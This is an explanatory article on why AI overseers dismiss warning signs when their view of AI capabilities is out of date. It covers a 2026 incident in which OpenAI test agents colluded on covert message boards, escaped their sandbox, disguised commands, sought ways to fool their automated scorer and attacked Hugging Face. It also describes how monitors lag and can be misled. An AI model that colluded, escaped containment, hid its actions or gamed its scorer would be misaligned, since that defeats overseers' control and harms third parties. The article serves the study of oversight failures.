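# How overseers explain away odd AI behavior when their picture of its capabilities is out of date

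## What does it mean to explain away a warning sign?

To explain away a warning sign is to see a real sign of danger, attribute it to an ordinary cause and move on. Companies that build AI systems use people and software to monitor them for dangerous behavior, and both assess strange events based on assumptions about what the system can do. AI systems gain abilities quickly, so these assumptions may fit last year's system better than the current one, which can lead an overseer to dismiss a real warning sign.

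Suppose a company is training an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as running commands or editing files, with little human direction. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what those commands can reach. The sandbox has no internet access, and it may contact only one internal server, which supplies software packages. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the on-call engineer receives a monitoring alert, an automatic message sent when activity crosses a limit or matches a suspicious pattern. The agent's machine has tried to connect to 300 other machines on the company's network within one minute.

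Several explanations come to mind, and each leans on a belief about the agent:

- A faulty setting is making the package installer hunt for its server. This is enough of an answer if the agent never touches the network except through the installer.
- A human intruder has taken over the machine. The engineer is assuming that a purposeful search of a network takes a person.
- The agent is stuck and is firing off commands more or less at random. That fits an agent too weak to string commands together into a plan.
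- The agent is cheating on its exercise by looking for a file with the answers. This is reassuring only if the agent would stop at the answers, or could not get out of the sandbox if it tried.

These beliefs affect what the engineer concludes even if nobody states them. If the engineer had seen a similar agent search a network last week and use what it found, they would interpret the same 300 connections quite differently.

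### The terms

An overseer is a person, team or automated monitor whose job is to notice and judge what an AI system does. An anomaly is an observed behavior that was unlikely given the overseer's expectations. A warning sign is an anomaly that really is evidence of a dangerous capability or tendency. A benign explanation is one that calls for no serious action, and an overseer explains away a warning sign by seeing it and accepting a benign explanation for it. The intruder theory is a mixed case because it implies a serious problem with the company's security but none with the agent. The engineer may therefore spend the night changing passwords and let the training run continue.

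The beliefs listed above are capability assumptions, which are stated or unstated beliefs about what an AI system can or cannot do. The cheating in the last item is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known early case, in which a game-playing agent learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing a boat race. According to OpenAI, most reward hacks are simple shortcuts like this one, but they have grown more complex as models have become more capable. Because the term covers both a trivial shortcut and a break-in, it is easy to apply to new kinds of behavior.

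To choose among the explanations, the engineer should consider the base rate, which is how often something occurs before anyone looks at the particular evidence, and the likelihood, which is the probability of the observation if a given hypothesis is true. If nearly all weekend alerts come from faulty settings, the base rate favors a faulty setting. But a confused installer would probably try one address 300 times rather than 300 addresses once each, so the likelihood counts against that explanation. The engineer could also read the agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces on the way to an answer or action. Settling on the faulty setting without reading it would be premature closure, which means stopping at one explanation before checking reasonable alternatives.

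The problem is harder to correct when the right explanation is missing from the list. A misspecified model is a set of hypotheses that leaves out the truth or gets its predictions wrong. ("Model" here means the hypotheses in the overseer's head or software, not the AI model.) Suppose the agent is mapping the network to get out, and the engineer has never considered that an agent could. Careful reasoning then won't protect the engineer, because further evidence can make them surer of a wrong explanation.

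### Near neighbors

Explaining away a warning sign is easy to confuse with failing to see it. If the alert threshold had been 500 connections, the engineer would have received no message and had nothing to misjudge. Better sensors fix that problem, but they help much less when an engineer receives every alert and explains each one away.

Accepting a risk is also different from explaining away a warning sign. The engineer might conclude that the agent is exploring the network on purpose, estimate that it can do little harm before Monday, and let the run continue because restarting would set the work back a week. That may be a bad decision, but it does not rest on a mistaken explanation of where the traffic came from. The distinction is blurry, because the estimate of harm is also an assumption about the agent's capabilities. Records of real decisions often leave it unclear which of the two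 happened. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that on-call staff at OpenAI traced a June 2026 alert to AI agents and judged that the evaluation need not stop. That alone doesn't show whether they explained the alert away or accepted the risk.

Sometimes the cause really is a faulty setting, and an engineer who closes the alert for that reason has explained the anomaly, not explained it away. An engineer who is wrong may have the same evidence and write the same words in the log, so the two cases can feel identical until later facts separate them. A count of benign explanations in a company's records therefore cannot measure how often its staff explain things away. Treating every anomaly as dangerous doesn't solve the problem either, because it reduces misses (real warning signs taken for something harmless) but increases false alarms (harmless anomalies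 taken for warning signs).

### Seven responses to an anomaly

Explaining away covers some of the ways people respond to evidence that conflicts with their theory. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) sorts these responses into seven kinds, drawing on the history of science and on studies of students. In its account, a person who meets data their theory cannot explain, perhaps along with a rival theory, decides whether to believe the data, whether and how to explain them, and whether to change the theory.

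In the table, the engineer's theory is that the agent cannot act outside its sandbox. The middle columns follow Chinn and Brewer. The examples and the verdicts in the last column apply the definition of explaining away above, assuming the alert is a real warning sign.

| Response | Accepts the data? | Explains them? | Changes the theory? | The engineer's version | Explaining away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
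| Ignoring | No | No | No | Glances at the alert and clears it with forty others | No |
| Rejecting | No | Yes | No | "That sensor misfires every weekend." | Yes |
| Excluding | Yes or maybe | No | No | "Traffic is the network team's business. I look after the model." | Not by itself |
| Holding in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | "The agent can't be doing this. We'll find the real cause on Monday." | Not while the question stays open |
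| Reinterpreting | Yes | Yes | No | "The connections are real, but it's only the installer hunting for its server." | Yes |
| Peripheral change | Yes | Yes | Partly | "So agents will scan a network to cheat. They still can't get out." | Yes |
| Theory change | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Perhaps it can get out. Stop the run." | No |

Ignoring an alert is not explaining it away, because the engineer offers no explanation. Chinn and Brewer likewise note that someone who ignores data does not bother to explain them away. It is less clear whether excluding and abeyance count. Excluding the alert by handing it to the network team is sensible if that team investigates. But if the engineer comes to treat the handover itself as the answer ("it was a network thing"), they have accepted a benign explanation without stating one. Abeyance has much the same result when a ticket stays open until everybody has forgotten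 it.

Peripheral change is probably the hardest of the seven to notice, because the person has visibly learned something. One of Galileo's opponents looked through the telescope, conceded that there were mountains on the moon, and proposed that they lay inside a perfectly transparent crystal sphere. He accepted the observation but kept the belief that mattered to him, that the moon was a perfect sphere. An overseer can do the same for some time, granting after each incident that agents can do one more thing under one more special condition, while still believing that they cannot get out.

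Some of the evidence for the taxonomy comes from a 1982 study that Chinn and Brewer describe, in which chemistry undergraduates obtained correct laboratory results that contradicted their beliefs. 45% of them said the results were wrong. Just over half of that group named a specific fault in the method, while the others gave only a vague reason or simply asserted that there must have been a mistake. In experiments from 1986, a researcher told people trying to discover a rule that any result had a 20% chance of being wrong. They often threw out the results that contradicted their hypothesis, apparently assuming that these were the faulty ones. Similarly, overseers who know that their monitoring tool produces false alarms have a ready-made reason to discard the alerts that least fit their expectations.

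The taxonomy has held up reasonably well. Chinn and Brewer (1998) tested it in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* and found general support, though they concluded that it needed an eighth response. It lists kinds of response but doesn't show how common each is among engineers on night duty, who have less time than scientists and more at stake than students. Keeping one's theory despite an anomaly can also be reasonable. Physicists are right to ignore new perpetual-motion machines, and one physicist whom Chinn and Brewer quote estimated that a scientist who dismissed every claim of a great discovery out of hand would be right 95% of the time. An overseer who dismisses every strange alert may be right just as often, but the few alerts wrongly dismissed can do serious harm.

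### Acting on a picture of the system

Systems-safety engineers have a general account of why a wrong belief of this kind is dangerous. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, that treats a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, such as a pilot, a manager or a piece of software, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its set of beliefs about the thing it controls. (In people, this is usually called a mental model.) The engineer on call is a controller in this sense. Stopping the training run is a command, alerts and logs are feedback, and the engineer's assumptions about the AI's capabilities are part of the process model.

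Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which a process model can come to differ from reality:

- The controller receives incorrect feedback.
- It receives correct feedback and misinterprets or ignores it.
- The feedback arrives late or never arrives.
- The system's designers never provided the feedback at all.

Explaining away a warning sign means misinterpreting feedback that was received, while failing to see one mostly results from feedback that is late or missing. One of the handbook's examples of misinterpretation is an aircraft's automatic braking unit, which relies on readings of wheel speed. While the anti-skid function is working, the reading may drop to zero for a moment. If the unit's logic treats zero as a sign that the aircraft has stopped, it will not brake, although the aircraft is still rolling. The unit received the reading but derived the wrong aircraft state from it. According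 to the handbook, a controller may also ignore correct feedback because its process model lacks the conditions needed to update. In the engineer's case, the process model is a list of explanations that does not include an agent that can get out.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) applied this method, which is based on the STAMP theory of accidents, to systems that contain AI. They list six ways in which a controller's process model of an AI can fail. Three concern the AI's aims, including the case where it conceals them during testing, and a fourth concerns behavior that emerges when conditions drift from those of training. The other two are overestimating and underestimating the AI's capability. Overestimation leads people to rely on an AI for work it cannot do. A controller can underestimate an AI because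 new capabilities have emerged or because the AI was sandbagging (performing below its ability in tests), and then uses safety measures designed for a weaker system.

One hypothetical example is an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor chat groups and flag bomb threats. The human controllers do not realize that the agent has developed abilities beyond its original design, so they keep overseeing it as if its old limits still held. In one version, the agent deceives them and leaves some threats unflagged.

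Barrett and colleagues derived this checklist from a model of control, so it does not show how often underestimation leads to loss of control, or that it ever has. They also consider only human controllers and systems already in operation, which excludes the training run in the invented case, though nothing in the control loop seems to depend on that restriction. They note that when the controller is itself an AI, its process model comes from its own training. An automated monitor that learned from last year's incidents would therefore presumably still rely on assumptions from that time.

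Their entry on underestimation discusses safeguards that are too weak, but not misread alerts. Together with the handbook's account of misinterpreted feedback, it suggests that a single outdated belief can do harm twice, first when people design the sandbox and again when they read the alert that the sandbox has failed. The alert should correct the belief, but the person reading it interprets it through that same belief. Quiet periods make this worse. Barrett and colleagues, following Leveson, observe that organizations grow complacent when no failures have occurred, and that people's process models go out of date as the system they control changes. They recommend regular audits to catch such drift and a formal review whenever someone changes the system.

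## How quickly does a picture of AI capabilities go out of date?

The faster AI systems gain abilities, the more often overseers need to recheck their assumptions about what these systems can do. Researchers have measured how fast this happens for software work, where an overseer's picture of AI capabilities can be badly wrong within months.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress with the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs the AI on the same ones, and fits a curve showing how the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50%. An AI that succeeds at a two-hour task typically finishes it several times faster than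 a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI can work alone for two hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If an ability doubles every d months, a picture m months old is off by a factor of 2^(m/d). With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month-old picture is off by a factor of about 3.2, and a year-old picture by a factor of about 10.

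A tenfold error is easier to grasp as a change in an agent's chance of succeeding at a particular task. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the curves of success against task length for software tasks had an average slope of roughly 0.6, so the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time a task doubles in length. The odds on a fixed task rise by the same factor each time the agent's time horizon doubles. If the slope is still about the same, the odds grow 2.7-fold in six months and 7.4-fold in a year. A task that an agent completed one time in ten would then succeed about 23% of the time after six months and 45% after a year, so an engineer who correctly judged success unlikely would be wrong to say the same a year later.

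### Why the rate does not carry over to other abilities

These figures apply to software tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR's 2025 comparison, which is now old, used existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and data on Tesla's self-driving software, and found very different rates. The table applies the formula to four doubling times.

| Ability | Doubling time | Error after 6 months | Error after 12 months |
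|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (2025) | about 3 months | 4× | 16× |
| METR's software tasks (November 2026) | about 3.6 months | 3.2× | 10× |
| METR's software tasks (2019 to 2025) | about 7 months | 1.8× | 3.3× |
| Tesla self-driving (2025) | about 20 months | 1.2× | 1.5× |

Abilities that grow at similar rates can still be at very different levels. In the same comparison, agents that operated a computer through its screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than models had in coding and reasoning, though both were growing at similar rates. Anyone who judged those agents' computer use by their coding would have greatly overestimated it.

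Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics. Software can check the answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning (training by reward). Epoch AI cautioned that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. METR's latest results also show weaker performance on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

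Even within software, a tenfold rise in time horizon does not always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AIs, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

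The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 3.6-month doubling time is off by up to 10%, a year-old picture understates the horizons by a factor of between 8 and 13.

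A longer time horizon gives the engineer looking at 300 unexplained connections a reason to think that an agent could find a way out of its sandbox, because METR's tasks include some cybersecurity work. It is much weaker evidence about whether the agent would try to get out, would cooperate with other agents, or would hide what it had done.

### Forecasters lag too

People who study AI progress for a living have seen their forecasts fail within weeks or months. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, a new model had just been measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She now guessed that the longest horizon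 would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. That correction may have gone too far, since Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, which is close to her first guess. The tasks had changed in between, so the comparison is rough.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had changed little and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive of the group's August models had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that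 large by November.

They then revised their forecast of when an AI would be so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August the most bullish of them had given even odds that such an AI would arrive before 2029. By November all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The size of their error is uncertain, because METR said it would not be surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

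In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. General forecasting skill evidently did not make up for being further from the technology. This should worry any company that staffs its night shift with good engineers who rarely use the newest models.

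Some well-informed people have made the opposite mistake and expected too much of AI. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, described how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numbers for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's tasks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. An overseer who took the benchmark figures at face value could therefore expect too much of an agent doing ordinary work, and would tend to raise false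 alarms rather than miss real problems.

### Cotra's five mistakes about the Hugging Face attack

A forecast can miss by a factor of three and still be right about what kind of thing AI systems do. Cotra made a more basic sort of error in the summer of 2026, when she helped to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August she published a list of five things she had been very wrong about when the investigation began:

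- She knew that more than one model was involved, but assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, that one agent had started several helpers, or that the test used several agents by design. In fact 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack.
- She had seen reports that agents were "leaving notes" for each other and suspected a misunderstanding. The agents had set up several working message boards.
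- She thought they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. They already had a general method for getting the answers, and most of the attackers wanted information about the automated scorer so that they could fool it.
- Agents often helped the group at their own expense, and some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. Cotra doesn't record what she had expected here.
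- Before this case, she and her colleagues had not seen agents make sophisticated efforts to cover up misbehavior. About 7% of the transcripts they studied contained commands disguised as other commands.

The "notes" are the best example of how people come to accept a benign explanation. An AI model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task reaches that limit, many agents write a summary of the work so far and continue from it, a step called compaction. Cotra thought the reports might be a garbled reference to these summaries, or that agents had occasionally come across files written by others.

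It was sensible to guess that the reports of agents "leaving notes for each other" described compaction summaries, since agents routinely write these and a summary is a note that an agent leaves. The guess also explained why outsiders might describe the practice so oddly. In Chinn and Brewer's terms, it combined rejection with reinterpretation, because it meant that the reports were partly mistaken and that whatever was true in them was ordinary. An expert was probably more likely to make this guess than a newcomer, who might never have heard of compaction and might have taken the phrase literally.

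The two accounts differ on who reads the notes. An agent writes a compaction summary for itself, while a message board has many readers, some of whom reply. The difference was obvious once the investigators had the data, because the main board alone had received over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Someone who had only the phrase "leaving notes" could have asked who was reading them, but the compaction theory made that question seem unnecessary.

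Cotra compared the attack with the typical reward hack publicly documented six months earlier, in which a single agent edited the tests it had to pass or opened a file of answers. Her first guesses, that a few agents were separately looking for answers, fit that older type well. The older cases probably shaped her guesses, though she does not say so. Multiplying the old picture by 3.2 would not have fixed it, because the main changes were in how agents cooperated, what goals they pursued and how they concealed them. Her public admission in March that she had underestimated AI did not help, because she knew her picture was probably out of date but not which part of it was wrong.

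Her account is limited as evidence. She wrote it after learning the truth, when people often misremember what they used to believe, and it lists only her surprises, which leaves out whatever she got right. She had not yet seen the transcripts when she made the guesses, and she was not responsible for stopping anything. She also went on to investigate, so she did not dismiss the notes and forget them. Still, her account shows how readily a benign reading can occur to an expert on AI agents.

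### Why the picture lags

Part of the delay comes from testing. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, skips some models, and warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable ones. In September 2026, the newest measurement on its time-horizon page was from May 8, and the page listed three recent models without a measurement. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, and the longest horizon can slightly more than double in four months.

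Overseers inside AI companies face a different problem, since they may be watching a model still in training that hardly anyone has used. People outside have even less to go on. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about AI's effect on the company's research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions also keep overseers at other companies from learning what the newest systems can do.

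A test may also miss some of what a model can do. The result depends on the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step) and on how much text the model may produce before the test ends. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks and checks afterward whether the text limit held the model back. Other testers may be less careful. In March Cotra pointed out that agents given very precise instructions were already writing programs such as web browsers, which would take a person weeks or months and which nobody would have predicted from a horizon of 12 hours.

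Measurement gets harder as models improve, because long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It later called measurements above 16 hours on that set unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so an overseer who looked up the latest figure still could not have known whether the model's limit was closer to a morning's work or to more than a week's.

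*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) argues that experience on the job often doesn't correct a wrong picture of an AI's capabilities. People use the same AI for many kinds of work, so a good or bad result tells them little about its general ability, and new models arrive before they have learned what the old ones could do. Their feedback is also lopsided, because someone who overrides an AI's advice usually doesn't find out whether it was right. Overseers are in much the same position. An engineer who blames an alert on a faulty setting and lets the run continue learns nothing more about the alert unless something later breaks.

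Qi and Wang take these reasons from other people's research. Their own contribution is a theoretical model in which they assume the wrong belief and work out the losses it causes. In the model, a worker uses an AI on a series of projects. The AI completes a project correctly with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the AI's scale and α measures how well scale turns into success. If the worker spends time t checking and correcting each project, the probability rises to 1 − e^(−αs−t), but the worker gets through fewer projects. The worker knows s but has to guess α.

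Suppose αs is 0.5 and each project takes one unit of time to set up. The best checking time is then about 0.36 units. A worker who believes α is half its real value checks for about 0.77 units, more than twice as long, and ends up with about 4% fewer successful projects. Underestimating the AI is a mild error in this setting because it leads to extra checking. An overseer who underestimates an agent would tend to check less, because someone who thinks the agent is too weak to escape has less reason to check its alerts. The model contains no AI that could do harm, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm less checking would do.

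### Do AI monitors have the same problem?

Many automated monitors are AI models, and as Barrett and colleagues noted, an AI controller gets its process model from its training. The training data end at a fixed date, the training cutoff. Suppose a company puts a monitor into service nine months after its cutoff and uses it for six months. By the end, the monitor's knowledge is 15 months old, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months, software horizons would have grown about 18-fold since the cutoff. The real lag is probably longer, because much of what people wrote just before the cutoff would have been about models that were already months old.

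That argument doesn't show that monitors explain things away. A monitor told to flag every attempt to reach an outside address doesn't have to judge whether the agent could succeed. The danger is greater when the monitor has to decide whether a series of odd commands is an escape attempt or a malfunctioning package installer.

Companies can update a monitor by training it on recent incidents or describing them in its instructions. How much this helps depends on how well the people writing the update understand those incidents. If someone had briefed a monitor using Cotra's first theory of the July attack, they would have told it that notes between agents were probably harmless summaries.

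A company could test its monitors for this weakness. It could ask a monitor which tasks current agents can complete, then compare the answers with measured results. It could also show the monitor the same transcript twice, describing the agent once as a model from two years ago and once as a current one. If the monitor is less suspicious when the agent is described as older, its verdicts depend on what it assumes the agent can do, and the company should keep the description up to date.

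## What happened to the warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI staff had first seen signs of the behavior behind the attack more than six weeks earlier, and they investigated related activity twice before the breach began on July 11. Staff may have underrated what they saw because their picture of what agents could do was out of date. Poor communication, familiarity with cheating by agents and pressure to finish tests could also explain much of their response.

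The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes and turned off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. The agents had no direct internet access and got their software from an internal package server running Artifactory. The two models that took part in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, and a highly persistent research model it never intended to release.

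OpenAI gave the dates and the main decisions in a technical report on August 26, 2026, on which the table draws.

| Date (2026) | What staff saw | Who saw it | How they read it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | No record | No record of any action |
| June 27 | A scan of the research network | Responders, after an automatic alert | Agents taking ExploitGym were behind it | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
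| July 4 to 7 | The package server failed and showed signs of a break-in | Incident responders | Someone had gained administrator control of the server; no record of whom they blamed | Rebuilt the server, closed the known gaps, resumed tests |
| July 17 | Hugging Face's announcement of an attack | OpenAI staff | A supplier's breach might have exposed OpenAI's data | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
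| July 19 | Unusual requests involving the package server's accounts | Responders, after an automatic alert | Models in ExploitGym were misbehaving; no link to Hugging Face | Began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Responders | OpenAI's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and began containment |

For most dates, OpenAI reports what staff concluded about the source of the activity but not why they thought their response was enough. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company had included essentially no employee reasoning. Any account of what the responders were thinking must therefore be inferred from what they did.

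### Late May: a team sees the message board

The message board began on May 12, when an agent in training needed a file that it could not reach, guessed that another agent might have it, and left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for the server. By May 26, some agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server.

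At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whether it told anyone. Mowshowitz writes that the team decided not to interfere, halt the work or tell anyone more senior. That fits the outcome, but he is inferring that the team made a decision. The team may instead have left the question open and never returned to it, which Chinn and Brewer would call abeyance, or thought it was someone else's responsibility, which they would call exclusion.

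Benign explanations were easy to find. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, so messages between agents were not strange in themselves. It also let some training runs use the internet through a controlled cache. To tell acceptable behavior from a breach, someone had to check what a particular agent was allowed to access. There is no evidence that the team explained the sighting this way, but an engineer used to seeing agents exchange messages and fetch web pages might well have thought it was normal.

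The missed chance mattered because training reinforces whatever earns a reward. OpenAI began training its "highly persistent" model on June 11, according to Willison's timeline of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The model had access to the message board and the improvised internet connection during training. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that had contributed to the model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication had stayed roughly level, so an overseer who only counted incidents would have seen little change, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, had risen sharply.

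CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, cited researchers who found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials on May 26, and said it had no evidence linking that activity to the July breach. Nothing in its account suggests that staff noticed the May activity on Hugging Face at the time, so they probably failed to detect it.

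### June 27: responders identify the agents and let them continue

On June 27, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to learn which ones answer. The alert closely resembled the invented one about 300 connections. OpenAI's responders correctly traced the scan to agents taking ExploitGym, rather than blaming a faulty setting or a human intruder. They found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way to reach the rest of the network. On-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

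On June 27, the responders investigated the activity and correctly identified its source. The claim in a heading of The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* that OpenAI apparently ignored its warning signs is therefore wrong about that day. If the responders made a mistake, it was in judging how much the activity mattered.

The advice alone doesn't show how they judged the scan. They may have explained away the warning sign, reasoning that agents taking a hacking test will naturally scan networks. They may have recognized the scan as misbehavior but expected it to go no further. Or they may have seen a real danger and accepted it because stopping a large test is expensive.

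The responders may also have underestimated what was happening. The day before, agents had gained administrator rights on the package server and created two administrator accounts. OpenAI writes that responders who investigated again on July 5 were "this time finding evidence" of an unauthorized account, which suggests the June investigation had not found one. If so, the on-call staff knew the agents were communicating with each other and moving around the network, but didn't know the agents controlled the server they were using to do it.

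### July 4 to 7: a repair that lasted two days

The agents' heavy traffic brought the package server down late on July 4. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5, and WIRED noted that the company has not explained the delay. Responders found the unauthorized account and other changes that gave someone administrator control. They took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. They reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on July 6, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7.

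This was competent work for the flaw they had found. They removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the routes that the agents had used and restricted what agents could ask the server to do. The repair passed an early test on July 6, when three attempts to reach outside addresses failed. But just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the internet by another route. Later that day, the agents recreated the message board by writing messages in folder names.

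The repair also did not remove the agents' reasons for cheating. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task and a very large budget to work on it had a strong reason to look for another way around the rules.

The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board on July 5 and 6, according to OpenAI, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote in an August post on X, quoted by WIRED, that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point" and added, "Investigative thesis of that day is wildly different from what we know now."

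Stuckey's remark confirms that the investigators had a working thesis when the tests resumed, and that it later proved badly wrong. It is unclear from the remark what the thesis was. The investigators might have suspected an outsider who had obtained the shared credentials, or a handful of agents cheating separately. OpenAI's repairs don't show which, because removing shared credentials makes sense in either case.

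### July 8 to 13: what the agents did unobserved

Most of what outsiders know about the following days comes from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced how the message board grew after OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran the research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

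The agents coordinated the work with some skill. One handed out about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Some recruited agents that had little budget left, persuading them to run experiments that might wreck their own tasks. Once the attack was under way, agents that found the board joined in quickly. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period took part, even though they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

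The agents were often explicit in their chains of thought about what they were doing, although the investigators found excerpts hard to interpret without a lot of context. One agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Many agents wanted to tamper with their own transcripts, but in every case Wijk and colleagues saw, their stated aim was to fool the test's automated scorer, not a human reader. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. It acknowledged that its monitoring of chains of thought had concentrated on coding agents used inside the company, not on research runs like these. The main failure between July 8 and July 13 was therefore probably that nobody was looking at these runs. The company says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

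The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks, which is the more familiar kind of cheating and was Cotra's first guess. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly seeking information about the scorer. The difference matters because an overseer might expect agents looking for solutions to stop once they had them.

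### The limits of the outside inquiry

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which had first planned for two. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data they reviewed came from July 7 or later. They could not question the research model. OpenAI supplied their data, about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and could remove nonpublic information from what they published. The investigators took no payment, and they stated that the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

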